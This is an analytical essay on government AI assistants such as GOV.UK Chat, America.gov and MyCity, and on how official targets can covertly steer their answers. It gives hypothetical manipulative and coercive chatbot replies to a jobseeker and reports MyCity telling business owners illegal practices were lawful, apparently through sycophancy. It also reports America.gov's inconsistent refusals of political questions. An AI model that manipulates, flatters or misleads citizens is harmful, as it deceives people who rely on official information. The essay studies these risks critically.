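# Government AI assistants and the steering of citizens toward official targets

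## Government assistants, official targets and the meaning of steering

A government assistant is a conversational AI system that a public body offers to citizens for information or services. People can ask it, in their own words, when a tax return is due or whether they qualify for childcare support. Public bodies that run these assistants usually also have official targets, which are measurable results they want from citizens' behaviour, such as more people enrolling in a scheme, more tax paid on time or fewer calls to a helpline. This becomes a problem if a target influences the assistant's answers, because the person asking may well take the reply for a neutral account of the rules.

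Britain's GOV.UK Chat, a current example, launched in May 2026 inside the government's mobile app, where people can ask it a question instead of searching 80,000 pages of official guidance. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had by then asked it over 15,000 questions during a quiet release that began in March. The most popular topics were tax, driving and transport, and benefits. The service "does not attempt to provide advice".

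GOV.UK Chat is built on a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and writes answers in ordinary language. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the system handles a message. The system first classifies the message, since a greeting or a request for advice needs different handling from a factual question. It then finds relevant passages in the published guidance. The model receives those passages along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that citizens usually never see. This prompt restricts the model to GOV.UK guidance and style. Filters called guardrails check both the question and the draft answer, and block or change certain ones.

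### Scripted chatbots

Public bodies used chatbots long before they had language models. Singapore's government technology agency conceived Ask Jamie in 2014 and has since put it on 70 agency websites, according to GovTech's *'Ask Jamie' Virtual Assistant*. The US immigration service launched Emma in December 2015. In Norway, Kommune-Kari has answered residents' questions since 2017 and now covers about 100 municipalities. *The Human Likeness of Government Chatbots*, by Følstad, Larsen and Bjerkreim-Hanssen, explains that Kommune-Kari's software predicts what the user wants from the typed question, then returns a prewritten answer. The US tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant has no free typing and instead asks a series of set questions, following the replies down a decision tree to a result.

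In all these tools, the user's input only selects among prewritten texts, as the law professor Sarah Lawsky points out in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect*. An official wrote every sentence, so an outsider with the whole script could in principle find any that were slanted. A language model instead composes a new answer for each person. One line in the system prompt can slant thousands of replies that no official has read, and each reply can use anything the person has just typed about themselves.

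Lawsky also points out that a chatbot can leave people with the impression that it is talking "just to them", even when they know it is a machine, whereas nobody thinks this of a printed leaflet. People reacted this way in the 1960s to ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own remarks back into questions. The effect is not universal. Følstad and colleagues interviewed 16 Norwegian users and analysed more than 2,600 dialogues with Kommune-Kari, and found that people mostly treated it like a search engine, with brisk requests and little small talk. But Kommune-Kari was scripted, while a language model fits its wording to the person, whatever the purpose behind the wording, so the impression of personal advice is harder to dismiss.

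### How behavioural science entered government

Officials were trying to shift citizens' behaviour through wording and layout before governments had AI assistants. The best-known method is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without forbidding any or changing their price much. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein popularised the term in a 2008 book. According to Prospect's *Inside the nudge unit*, the book attracted the interest of Steve Hilton, an adviser to David Cameron, and Hilton helped set up the Behavioural Insights Team in Downing Street after Cameron became Prime Minister in 2010. David Halpern led it with a staff of seven. The team regularly ran randomised trials, in which officials compare how people respond to an old letter or procedure with how another group responds to a new one. By 2019 a London conference on the subject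 drew delegates from more than 60 countries, Halpern wrote in Civil Service Quarterly's *Finding the 'unicorns'* (2019). The team left government in stages and has belonged wholly to the charity Nesta since December 2021, according to its profile on a jobs site, Impactpool's *BIT*.

### What governments want citizens to do

Official targets fall into five rough kinds.

- Take-up, meaning the share of eligible people who claim a benefit or use a service. Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions, which Institute for Government's *Nudge Unit* calls the biggest application of nudging in British policy, served a target of this kind.
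- Compliance with legal duties. Paying tax on time and turning up in court were both among the Behavioural Insights Team's early projects.
- Health behaviour, such as attending a screening appointment, taking prescribed medicine or having a vaccine.
- Lower service costs. The US immigration service hoped that Emma would take pressure off call centres that were receiving over a million calls a month (it made little difference). Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, reports a similar hope for GOV.UK Chat.
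- Political belief or loyalty: support for a policy, a party or the ruling order.

Some official targets serve the citizen and some do not, and the label alone is rarely enough to tell which. The British government set up its nudge unit, the Behavioural Insights Team, to help people "make better choices for themselves", according to the coalition agreement quoted in the Institute for Government's *No 2 to No 10*. The team's account of its first two years lists another objective, a return of at least ten times what the unit cost. The two objectives often go together. For example, someone who pays a tax bill promptly avoids a penalty and saves the tax office from sending a reminder.

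Official targets and citizens' own goals can also differ. In one of the team's early trials, jobcentre advisers had claimants plan the coming week's job search instead of going over the previous week's. Halpern reports the results partly as the share of jobseekers off benefits after three months. That share rises when jobseekers find work or when they give up claiming without finding any.

In other cases the state's need more clearly came first, whatever the merits of the policy. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) describes how Washington State, short of money for its parks, turned an optional $5 fee into one that drivers pay unless they opt out. It also describes how the US Departments of Defense and Education insisted that schools give pupils' contact details to military recruiters unless a parent objected. Steering political beliefs is a different matter, because those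 in government would be shaping the views of the voters who are supposed to judge them.

### Five answers to one question

In a hypothetical example, a ministry runs an employment service, and 100,000 jobseekers use its assistant each month. Of these, 20%, or 20,000 people, enrol in a training course that the ministry pays for, and the ministry wants that share to rise. An increase to 22% would mean 2,000 more people a month. The course is voluntary, and declining it does not affect anyone's payments. It suits some jobseekers but wastes the time of others.

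One of them types: "Do I have to take this course?" The assistant could answer in at least five ways.

| Kind of influence | The answer |
|---|---|
| Information | "No. It is voluntary, and your payments stay the same if you decline." |
| Persuasion | "No, it is voluntary. But you mentioned warehouse work, and the course includes a forklift certificate that many warehouses ask for." |
| Nudge | "No, it is voluntary. There is a place in your name for Monday, and you can cancel it here with one tap." |
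| Manipulation | "Your group starts on Monday. People who are serious about finding work don't usually miss it." |
| Coercion | "Yes. If you have not enrolled by Friday, your payments will stop." |

The informing answer gives the jobseeker only the facts. The persuading answer argues for the course with a reason the jobseeker can check and reject. The nudge uses a default, which takes effect if the person does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein expect large numbers of people to end up with a default whether or not it is good for them. Cancelling takes one tap, so the nudge still fits Sunstein's (2025) description, in *Nudges and Nudging*, of an approach that steers people but lets them "go their own way". Whether such nudges are acceptable is a separate dispute.

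Manipulation is harder to define. It works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it, but philosophers disagree about what counts as doing that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups the main accounts by whether they treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. The answer given to the jobseeker has elements of all three. It skips the question, which lets the jobseeker infer a duty that does not exist, and it adds a little guilt, though every word of it may be true.

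In a popular version of the first account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Critics usually object that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative but visible. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides the intention. This doesn't clearly answer the objection, since a nagging teenager's intention is no secret either, but it fits a government assistant fairly well. According to the encyclopedia's entry, exaggerating the benefits of an option probably works best on someone who believes they are getting objective advice. People expect objective advice from an official information service.

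Coercion changes the options themselves. In the example, no rule links the course to payments, so the last answer is a false threat. If the ministry later made the course compulsory, the same two sentences would accurately describe a coercive rule, and withholding them would do the jobseeker a disservice. To classify a reply, one therefore has to know the rules and the aims of the people who configured the assistant, as well as the wording.

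The same goes for the forklift answer. It looks like honest persuasion, and it would be if the assistant had mentioned the certificate because this jobseeker wanted warehouse work. The identical sentence would not be honest persuasion if the assistant were following a system prompt instruction to find every user some reason to enrol.

### Covert steering

Covert steering means shaping answers to serve an official target without telling the citizen, so that the answers differ from what an adviser serving only the citizen would say. All three of these conditions must hold, and each has borderline cases.

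The first condition is that a target shapes the answer. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, tested the US tax authority's decision-tree tool on the case of a student with a swimming scholarship whose parents want to know if it is taxable. The tool asks how much of the money was payment for required services. The parents think of the compulsory swim meets and select "All", and the tool classes the scholarship as taxable. Yet under an official ruling of 1977, an athletic scholarship is not taxable as long as the university would not cancel it if the student became unable to compete, and the tool has no question about that. The family could therefore pay tax they may not owe. But the same tool also told a car salesman that he could deduct the cost of a business degree, although the tax authority has often fought such claims in court. Errors in both directions point to oversimplification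 rather than a revenue target, so the scholarship answer is not covert steering. It would come much closer to steering if officials learned of the mistake and left it uncorrected because it brought in money.

Steering also means that the citizen is not told. Suppose the ministry discloses in an online register of government algorithms that its assistant promotes training. The Government Digital Service has a public entry of this kind for GOV.UK Chat, which describes the system and names Anthropic as the outside company involved. A journalist or researcher can learn a good deal from such an entry, but a jobseeker typing on a phone will almost certainly never see it. Washington State, by contrast, gave each driver an explanation of the change to its park fee. It seems sensible to count disclosure only when it reaches the person before they choose. A register entry usefully makes the ministry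 answerable to the public, but it does not inform the jobseeker.

The third condition is a departure from what an adviser serving only the citizen would say. That adviser is imaginary, but the comparison is still workable. Blank and Osofsky make it for Emma with the example of a permanent resident of the United States who spent more than a year in Canada during the pandemic. Emma's guidance could leave her afraid to try to return. A lawyer would give her the same general rule but add that border officers have discretion and may well use it in her favour.

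This condition is hard to apply to omissions. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a speaker who sincerely believes a conclusion, knows a true fact that seems to count against it, and withholds that fact for fear of misleading the listener. Suppose half of last year's trainees were still out of work six months later, but the course had taken on people with unusually poor prospects. An assistant might omit the figure to avoid misleading the jobseeker, as a good adviser might, or to protect enrolment. One way to tell is to ask whether the assistant would have included the figure if the ministry had wanted fewer people on the course.

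Covert steering will often be visible only across many conversations. When the course suits a jobseeker, the steered answer and the adviser's answer can be word for word the same, and nothing has gone wrong in that conversation. But the instruction behind the steered answer applies to all 100,000 users, including those whom a good adviser would have told not to bother.

### Why a government is not just another provider

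Shops also use chatbots to get something from customers, but most customers know this, and they can go elsewhere. A jobseeker has only one employment service and an immigrant only one immigration authority, so they have no alternative if they distrust the assistant.

Official answers also carry unusual weight. Most people have no lawyer to check them against the law, and Blank and Osofsky conclude that government explanations are "practically binding" for most of the public. They do not bind the agency, however. If the car salesman claims the deduction and the tax authority objects, it can still demand the money whatever the tool told him, and the tool is not on the list of sources that a taxpayer can cite to show a reasonable basis for the claim. In a later book chapter, Blank and Osofsky (2025, *Automated Legal Guidance*) note that many agencies must enforce the law as well as explain it.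 The employment service has both duties. "People who are serious about finding work don't usually miss it" is mildly annoying from a company that sells courses, but much more serious from the office that can stop a jobseeker's payments.

Kommune-Kari has no access to a user profile, and GOV.UK Chat warns people not to share personal information, so neither can tailor its answers much. But the US immigration service has suggested that its assistant, Emma, may need to verify users' identities to give more personalised answers, and an employment service already holds a claimant's work history and payment record. Using those details would make an employment service's assistant more helpful, but also better at identifying what persuades a particular person.

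Some arguments favour the government. Ministers answer to voters for their targets, as no company does for its sales figures, and an elected government that promised more training has some justification for promoting it. Many targets also protect people who are not in the conversation. An adviser loyal only to the citizen would have no reason to care about the hospital that a tax bill pays for, so a government assistant is not necessarily wrong to answer differently from that adviser.

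Governments owe citizens equal treatment. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates language models for governmental use in Dutch, holds that technology in public administration should serve all citizens without systematic preference for particular groups, opinions or backgrounds. An employment service would be failing in a duty if it pressed its training course hardest on the people most likely to give in, even though a company that did the same with its customers would be doing ordinary marketing.

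## Identify what governments have deployed and what each assistant is for

A judgement about steering starts with what the operator wants the assistant to achieve. Officials leave evidence of this in their launch announcements, their statements to funders, and the figures they collect afterwards. Where these differ, the figures deserve the most weight, because staff tend to work towards the numbers their managers ask about, while launch speeches commit officials to little.

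In the employment service example, suppose the ministry announced its assistant as a way to get jobseekers answers faster, and told the treasury that it would cut calls to advisers. Suppose also that the minister now gets a monthly report on the share of users who enrol in the training course, currently 20%. This shows there is pressure to raise enrolment, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed the assistant's answers. Whoever writes the system prompt hears the enrolment figure every month but probably isn't told about the jobseekers whom the assistant rightly talked out of the course.

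### What America.gov is for

The US federal government launched an assistant, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The homepage describes the site as the place to start with "whatever you need from the government", according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). President Trump promised to make getting what people need from the government "dramatically easier, faster, and more convenient", according to New Vision's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026).

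The stated public purpose is therefore convenience, but official documents also mention cost. The National Design Studio, a White House office that Trump created in August 2025, built the site. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the new office gave it the job of reducing duplicate design costs as well as improving people's dealings with government. A month before the launch, Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, wrote in *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* that bad digital services push the public towards "more costly and often less secure phone, in-person, or paper-based interactions". His memo concerns Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, and does not discuss a chatbot. But Trump's order on America.gov requires agencies to finish the Login.gov work that the memo set them, so it seems fair to read the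 two together.

Officials have also said how they will recognise success. Mary Bati, the studio's chief information officer, hopes to count "the hours that we're saving Americans at home" (FedScoop, *Next up for America.gov?*, 2026). Ed Forst, head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which operates the site, said that if the government gets it right, "more people will do more with the government" (Will, *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*, 2026).

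Those two measures would reward different answers. An assistant meant to save people hours should tell someone who does not qualify for a benefit to go no further. If its managers count how much people do with the government, they have less reason to care whether that person wastes an afternoon. Neither remark is a formal numerical target, and a conference speech is limited evidence. Still, Forst's version is close to a take-up target, and the homepage mentions no such target.

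When America.gov launched, FedScoop could not establish how the government had procured the AI models, and the White House did not immediately answer its questions about contracts. Will reports that the GSA had a general agreement giving agencies access to Google's Gemini models for $0.47 each, due to expire on 15 November. If America.gov runs under a similar deal, officials may not have had to write a spending request setting out expected savings.

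### The launch and the executive order

Joe Gebbia, the Airbnb co-founder who became the government's chief design officer in 2025, led the project. He told CNBC that Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok power the site. Google has confirmed its part, and Kelly (2026), in *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*, predicts that the site will help 100 million people.

People can type a question into America.gov without an account and get a short answer with links to official pages. They can also ask aloud in English, Spanish or French, or upload a PDF of a letter from an agency and ask about it, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). The answers draw on roughly 29,000 government websites. Gebbia described the system as "trained specifically on one official source of truth", but "trained" is probably imprecise, since Gemini and Grok are general models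 that learned about American politics from far more than government pages. He also said that changes to a government website reach America.gov immediately, which suggests that the system looks pages up when someone asks, as GOV.UK Chat does.

Trump signed Executive Order 14432 at the launch event. Its main terms, as reported by FedScoop, by Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, and by a blog that follows the government's official journal, in Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026), are these:

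- America.gov is to become "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online".
- Covered services are those with more than 100,000 users a year. Tax filing with the Internal Revenue Service, the Department of War and the intelligence agencies are outside the order.
- The budget office has 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect.
- Login.gov will check users' identities.
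- The site must not create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.
- The AI must be accurate, reliable and transparent. (The order calls it "super intelligence", the term that another order of the same day requires.)

Tax filing, the federal service with the most obvious compliance target, is excluded from the chatbot. The exclusion applies to filing as a service and does not clearly stop the chatbot from answering questions about tax. Officials plan to add services including Medicare and Social Security, where the government has an interest in both take-up and cost.

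The promise about records is narrower than it may sound. Bureaucracy Times points out that Trump's order forbids a shared store of records but requires a shared way of proving identity. Each agency could keep its own files while one login opened all of them, and the order doesn't specify what traces that login leaves. This is the blog's own inference, though the distinction is sound.

So far the site only provides information. Gebbia said that from 2027 people would be able to complete some tasks on it, such as sending in documents to change their name after marriage. Bati has since given an earlier date for passports. In the interview that FedScoop covered on 5 November, she expected online applications to start going live in December 2026 and to be open to the "vast majority of Americans" by the end of 2027. She called the site a "doorway", and the State Department will still decide who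 gets a passport.

An assistant that only provides information can steer people only through its wording and what it leaves out. If it also handles forms, it can fill in a box or list one option first. The nudge in the jobseeker example, a place on Monday's course reserved in the person's name, requires an assistant that can book courses.

### Two days of changing answers

America.gov's makers present it as politically neutral. The Associated Press (AP), Agence France-Presse (AFP) and several staff at the news site Axios immediately tested that claim, mostly by asking the chatbot about things Trump has said. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports the Axios results, and *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) carries AFP's account.

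| When | Who asked | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, launch | AP | Official sources show no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result |
| 29 September, launch | Axios | Answers contradicting Trump on the 2020 election and the Capitol attack of 6 January 2021 |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | AP | Refusals of "political questions" |
| 30 September, about 9:15 am | Lotz, Axios | Refusals on the 2020 winner, 6 January and Barack Obama's birthplace |
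| 30 September | An Axios editor in New Jersey | Refusals on the same questions |
| 30 September | An Axios colleague in Arkansas | Biden won, by 306 electoral votes to 232 |
| 30 September | AFP | A refusal on election fraud, but an answer contradicting Trump on inflation |
| 30 September, by late afternoon | Lotz, Axios | Answers again on all three of the morning's questions |

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, reported that on the first day the answers generally relied on government records, even where those records contradicted the administration. The answers therefore did not start out slanted towards the president. The refusals do need explaining, as does their inconsistency.

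Somebody may have added a line to the system prompt or a guardrail for election questions. Either change could turn answers into refusals within minutes, which would fit what AP saw during Trump's speech. The refusals that Axios and AFP received also contain the same statement, that the chatbot does not provide "political commentary", which looks like a written rule. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that chance could be responsible, but that the guardrails could also be making the output "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants".

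This explanation has a problem, because if officials meant to protect the president from contradiction, they did it badly. On 30 September AFP still got a reply from the chatbot that official price data do not support his claim about the "worst inflation ever". Lotz was getting election answers again by the afternoon. The rule may also have been there from the start and caught questions unevenly, or someone may have written a sensible rule too broadly and then narrowed it.

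David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, suggested that the replies may have varied by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a question on the edge of what the model treats as too political may get an answer one time and a refusal the next. That would explain why Axios colleagues got different replies on the same day, but it explains less well why the answers seem to have come first and the refusals later. If the chatbot had refused half of all such questions from the beginning, the chance of ten answers in a row would have been only about one in a thousand. But the Axios and AFP stories give selected exchanges and no count of attempts, so nobody can do this calculation with the real numbers.

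Nesting also mentioned the two models, Gemini and Grok. They may treat the same question differently, and if the site sends some questions to each, two people typing identical words at the same moment could get different replies. A change in how the site divides the questions would then look like a change of policy to outsiders.

His last suggestion was that the assistant was reusing stored answers. According to its privacy notice, America.gov may keep a response for up to two hours, and it recognises a repeated question by a hash, a short code computed from the text. A user who types a common question could therefore receive an hour-old reply, while a colleague who words it differently gets a new one. Two hours is too short for storage to connect the refusals during Trump's speech with those the next morning, unless the system kept producing new refusals in between. But storage could obscure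 the effect of any other cause. If somebody changed the assistant's instructions, for example, some users would still receive old answers for a while, so the inconsistent answers are not evidence against that theory.

The White House replied that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable federal information, which neither confirms nor denies a change. The GSA did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the guardrails, and the chatbot told Axios that it could not share its internal instructions, although the order signed the day before had promised transparent AI. Any instructions the chatbot recited would have been poor evidence, because a model can make up a plausible set.

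Outsiders therefore could not tell why refusals seemed to rise and fall. They would have needed the system prompt with the date of each change, the rule for dividing questions between the models, and a record of which replies came from storage. More careful questioning, with fixed wording and many repeats, could have shown whether refusals really rose and fell, but not the cause.

Even an instruction to refuse would not automatically be covert steering. A passport clerk might well decline to discuss the 2020 election, and a service that avoids the whole subject treats all sides alike. The refusal raises suspicion because the winner is a matter of official record, and that record contradicts the person who runs the government. The rule served a target for citizens' political beliefs if someone added it to spare him embarrassment, but not if they added it to keep a services website out of arguments.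 The citizen would have seen the same refusal in either case.

### Kazakhstan, Singapore and other current systems

Kazakhstan has gone further than the United States in letting an assistant act. Its eGov GPT lets people describe the service they need and obtain it in the chat. Kemelova (2026), in *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*, reports that the assistant offered 50 services in August 2026 and had delivered services more than 20,000 times, and that the digital ministry planned to add at least 150 more services by the end of the year.

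The stated purpose of eGov GPT is to provide a simpler route to services, without a trip to a Public Service Center. The ministry tracks visits to the centers, which suggests that it wants fewer of them. Visits fell by 30% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but the assistant probably accounts for little of the drop, since the minister who announced the assistant described it as recently launched and his ministry was already moving its ten busiest services online.

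Singapore's government began testing a new chatbot with the public in August 2026. Officials want to make official information more accessible and say the chatbot will not replace helplines or the officers who deal with the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). They are in effect rejecting the cost target that Vought endorses in his memo. Helpline budgets over the next few years will show whether they keep to that position. The test is partly a change of technology, since Singapore already had an older assistant, Ask Jamie.

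Some assistants cover a much narrower subject. In October 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civil service, released a trial chatbot that answers questions about public data on the federal workforce. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the agency plans to connect the chatbot to America.gov. Users have no application to complete or benefit to claim, so a behavioural target is hard to imagine. A political target is easier to imagine, because the size of the federal workforce is a partisan issue.

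| Assistant and operator | Model supplier | Date | Scale | Stated purpose | Informs or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| America.gov, US General Services Administration | Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's Grok | Launched September 2026 | About 29,000 websites; Google hopes to help 100 million people | One easy entry point to federal services | Informs; applications planned, with passports first |
| eGov GPT, Kazakhstan's digital ministry | Unconfirmed | Announced as recently launched, August 2026 | 50 services, over 20,000 delivered | Services by chat without visiting a centre | Acts |
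| GOV.UK Chat, UK Government Digital Service | Anthropic | Launched May 2026 | 80,000 pages; over 15,000 questions before launch | Answers from official guidance | Informs |
| Singapore's new chatbot, GovTech and the Public Service Division | Unconfirmed | Public test, August 2026 | Trial | More accessible official information | Informs |
| Federal Workforce Data Chat, US Office of Personnel Management | Unconfirmed | Public test, October 2026 | Public workforce data | Easier access to those data | Informs |

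The scale figures measure different things, and none of them shows how many people acted on an assistant's answer. An operator would have to collect separate data to find out whether its assistant was changing behaviour.

### MyCity and the difference between error and steering

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot for business owners in 2023, using Microsoft's AI. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup found it telling landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and telling employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. Both are illegal in New York. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said in January 2026 that he intended to scrap the chatbot.

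MyCity's mistakes mostly favoured the business owner asking, while the US tax authority's tool erred in both directions. That pattern would suggest steering only if the city gained from it. But New York wants landlords to accept vouchers and employers to leave tips alone, and its own agencies enforce those rules, so the chatbot's answers went against official targets. A likelier cause is that language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, combined with poor use of the city's legal guidance.

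MyCity did harm even though its errors had no motive behind them. A tenant could lose a flat because a landlord believed the chatbot. Better sources and testing against the law would correct errors of this kind, but they would not correct an instruction to promote something, because every statement in a steered answer can be accurate.

The errors would be a different matter if the operator knew about them. The city left the chatbot online for a long time after The Markup published its findings. If the errors had saved the city money, that delay would have been hard to excuse as oversight.

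### Which targets governments declare

Every operator says its assistant is meant to make access easier. Lowering service costs is the next most common purpose. Operators rarely lead with it, but it appears in Vought's memo, in Kazakhstan's count of visits and in the British hope that GOV.UK Chat will take some pressure off helplines. Forst's remark about people doing more with the government comes closest to a declared take-up target. No operator in the table says its assistant is meant to raise tax payments, move people off benefits or win support for a policy.

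An assistant can also promote a particular behaviour openly. The US site realfood.gov, which promotes the dietary guidelines issued in January 2026, has offered visitors an AI tool, reportedly Grok, for questions about food. Visitors see the government's advice on what to eat before they reach the tool, so the target is hardly secret. Steering could still become covert if the tool presented contested nutritional claims as settled to support the guidelines, because visitors would not know which answers the campaign had shaped.

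No reporting on these systems has documented a case of covert behavioural steering. America.gov's refusals are the closest to a suspected case, but they concern political belief rather than behaviour.

The lack of reported cases of steering towards official targets is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone has looked. Reporters asked America.gov about elections and MyCity about the law, where a single bad answer is newsworthy. Steering would show up in answers to routine questions about forms and courses. The target most likely to influence those answers is probably cutting costs. An assistant could accurately describe how to apply for a pension online but never mention the phone number, which would save money but fail people who struggle with websites. Steering could be more serious in systems such as Britain's assistant for jobseekers and the language models in Chinese local government,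 where the body that answers the question may also be able to penalise the person who asked it.

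## Trace how an official target reaches the answers

A ministry that wants more people on a training course can influence its assistant's answers at eight points, and at several of them nobody needs to intend any steering. Developers reach them in roughly this order:

| Where a target can enter | What steering toward the course might look like | Trace it would leave | Public for GOV.UK Chat? |
|---|---|---|---|
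| Measure of success | Managers keep whichever version enrols the most people | Reports comparing versions | Criteria, and some results |
| Test questions | The ideal answer to any question about work mentions the course | The test set and its edit history | No |
| Documents for retrieval | The course brochure outranks the page on how to decline | Index settings, source links, page histories | Mostly |
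| System prompt | "Mention the course where relevant" | Dated versions of the prompt | No |
| Guardrails | A filter blocks answers that might put people off | Logs of blocked answers | Broad categories only |
| Training on outcomes | The model earns a reward whenever a user enrols | Scoring rule and training data | The operator states that it does none |
| Personal data | More pressure on people who gave in last time | Data fields sent with each question | Policy, but not practice |
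| Options and default actions | A place on Monday's course, already booked | The screens themselves | Not yet in use |

GOV.UK Chat is a useful case because its operator has published much about how it works. The first prototype dates from July 2023, and two public pilots followed. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked a version on the GOV.UK website 23,838 questions, and another 641 people later asked 2,670 questions through the mobile app. Trendall reports that the app had 563,000 registered users by the week of the official launch in May 2026. Any of them could opt in.

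The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* transparency record, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, is the most detailed public document. It dates from October 2025 and describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, so an outsider who relies on it is partly checking an earlier system.

### The measure of success

Developers need criteria to judge whether a new version of an assistant is better. The Government Digital Service chose six for GOV.UK Chat. Answers should stick to the retrieved guidance, address the question, get the facts right, include all the necessary details, be consistent and maintain "reputational safety", which means limiting the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content. None of the six measures what people do afterwards, so the criteria gave the team no reason to prefer a version that made more people claim or fewer people telephone. Reputational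 safety needs the most scrutiny, because a nervous official could use it to object to accurate answers that embarrass a minister.

Ministers also wanted other results. The government's launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool* (2026), says that call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and cites research suggesting that GOV.UK Chat could answer up to half of callers' questions. It also expresses the hope that retired people will claim money they are owed, such as Pension Credit, and promises that helplines will stay open. Fewer calls and more claims are both openly declared targets, and both can serve the citizen. Some pilot users said that an answer had saved them a phone call. But the number of calls also falls when people give up looking for the phone number.

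The number of calls is a proxy, an easily counted figure that stands in for what the operator wants. Optimising a proxy can do harm even if the proxy seemed sensible at first. For example, the employment service might compare two versions of its assistant by claims closed, the number of users who stop claiming benefits within three months.

| Per 1,000 users | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
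| Found work | 300 | 290 |
| Gave up claiming without finding work | 50 | 120 |
| Claims closed | 350 | 410 |

Version B wins because it closes 60 more claims, but ten fewer of its users find work and 70 more end up with neither a job nor a benefit. Across the service's 100,000 monthly users, that would mean 1,000 fewer people in work and 7,000 more who gave up.

Under version A, 86% of closed claims ended in a job, so an official looking at past figures could reasonably have thought closed claims were a good guide to people finding work. Under version B the share is 71%. Closed claims become a worse guide because the ministry is using them to choose between versions. An assistant can't create vacancies, but it can easily make claiming feel tedious, so much of the difference between versions will come from people giving up. If the ministry tried twenty versions and kept the one with the most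 closed claims, it would probably end up with one of the most discouraging.

This can happen without anyone writing a discouraging instruction. Version B might begin every answer with a full list of the documents a claimant must supply, which somebody added for completeness.

The statistics can also hide the harm. If the ministry tried each version on only 1,000 people, 60 extra closed claims would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a shortfall of ten jobs easily could be. An analyst could honestly report that version B closed more claims with no detectable effect on employment. The jump from 50 to 120 people giving up would be obvious, but only if the ministry had recorded why people stopped claiming. An investigator should therefore ask for the report that led the ministry to choose version B, and for whatever the ministry knows about what happened to the people whose claims were closed.

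### The test questions

Developers can't read every answer, so they write test questions, pair each with an ideal answer and score new versions of the assistant against those answers. Whoever writes the ideal answers therefore has a lot of influence over what the assistant tells people. An official at the employment service might answer the test question "Do I have to take this course?" with "No, it is voluntary, but many people find it helpful. Would you like to book a place?" A version that replied with a plain no would then lose marks for being incomplete. After a few rounds of improvement, the assistant would routinely offer to book a place, although no instruction mentioned doing so.

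The Government Digital Service has not published its set of questions and ideal answers for GOV.UK Chat. It uses language models as judges, and experts from other departments assess some of the answers. Those experts are the most likely to notice a mistake about benefits, but they also work for the bodies that have the targets, so it would help to know who wrote each ideal answer. Nothing published suggests that anyone has slanted an ideal answer.

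Without the test set, the published scores are hard to use as evidence about steering. GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published guidance, and the inaccurate answers often dealt with only part of the question. The 90% therefore measures how well the answers match what the government publishes, but an adviser serving only the citizen might add something the government doesn't publish.

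User satisfaction is even weaker evidence. The Government Digital Service reports that 73% of surveyed app users found GOV.UK Chat useful, apparently based on 45 responses. Even a much larger survey would miss covert steering, because people who never hear about an alternative have no reason to rate the answer poorly.

### The documents used for retrieval

GOV.UK Chat is supposed to answer only from GOV.UK guidance, so a fact missing from its search index will normally be missing from its answers. The team starts with more than 700,000 pages and uses their labels to remove those likely to contain personal data, along with some that would not suit a chatbot. About 100,000 pages remain, according to the transparency record (the figure at launch was 80,000). Software splits these pages into sections and looks for those closest in meaning to the question. It then adjusts the ranking by document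 type so that current and relevant guidance appears first.

A ministry could steer citizens at any of these steps. It could drop the page on how to decline a course, or give promotional pages more weight than pages of rules. The simplest method is to oversell the course in the guidance itself, because an assistant that repeats a slanted page will score well for accuracy. The Government Digital Service warns departments in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) that the assistant can "only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK".

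Outsiders can check this entry point better than the others. Each answer links to the pages it draws on, which anyone can read, and many of those pages have a dated list of updates. According to the Government Digital Service's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* (2026), a settings file in the application's code also lists the types of document in the index. Most of that code is public. A reader who knows the benefit system could use all this to find a slanted page. The ranking weights are harder to judge because the team's account of them explains their purpose but doesn't give their values.

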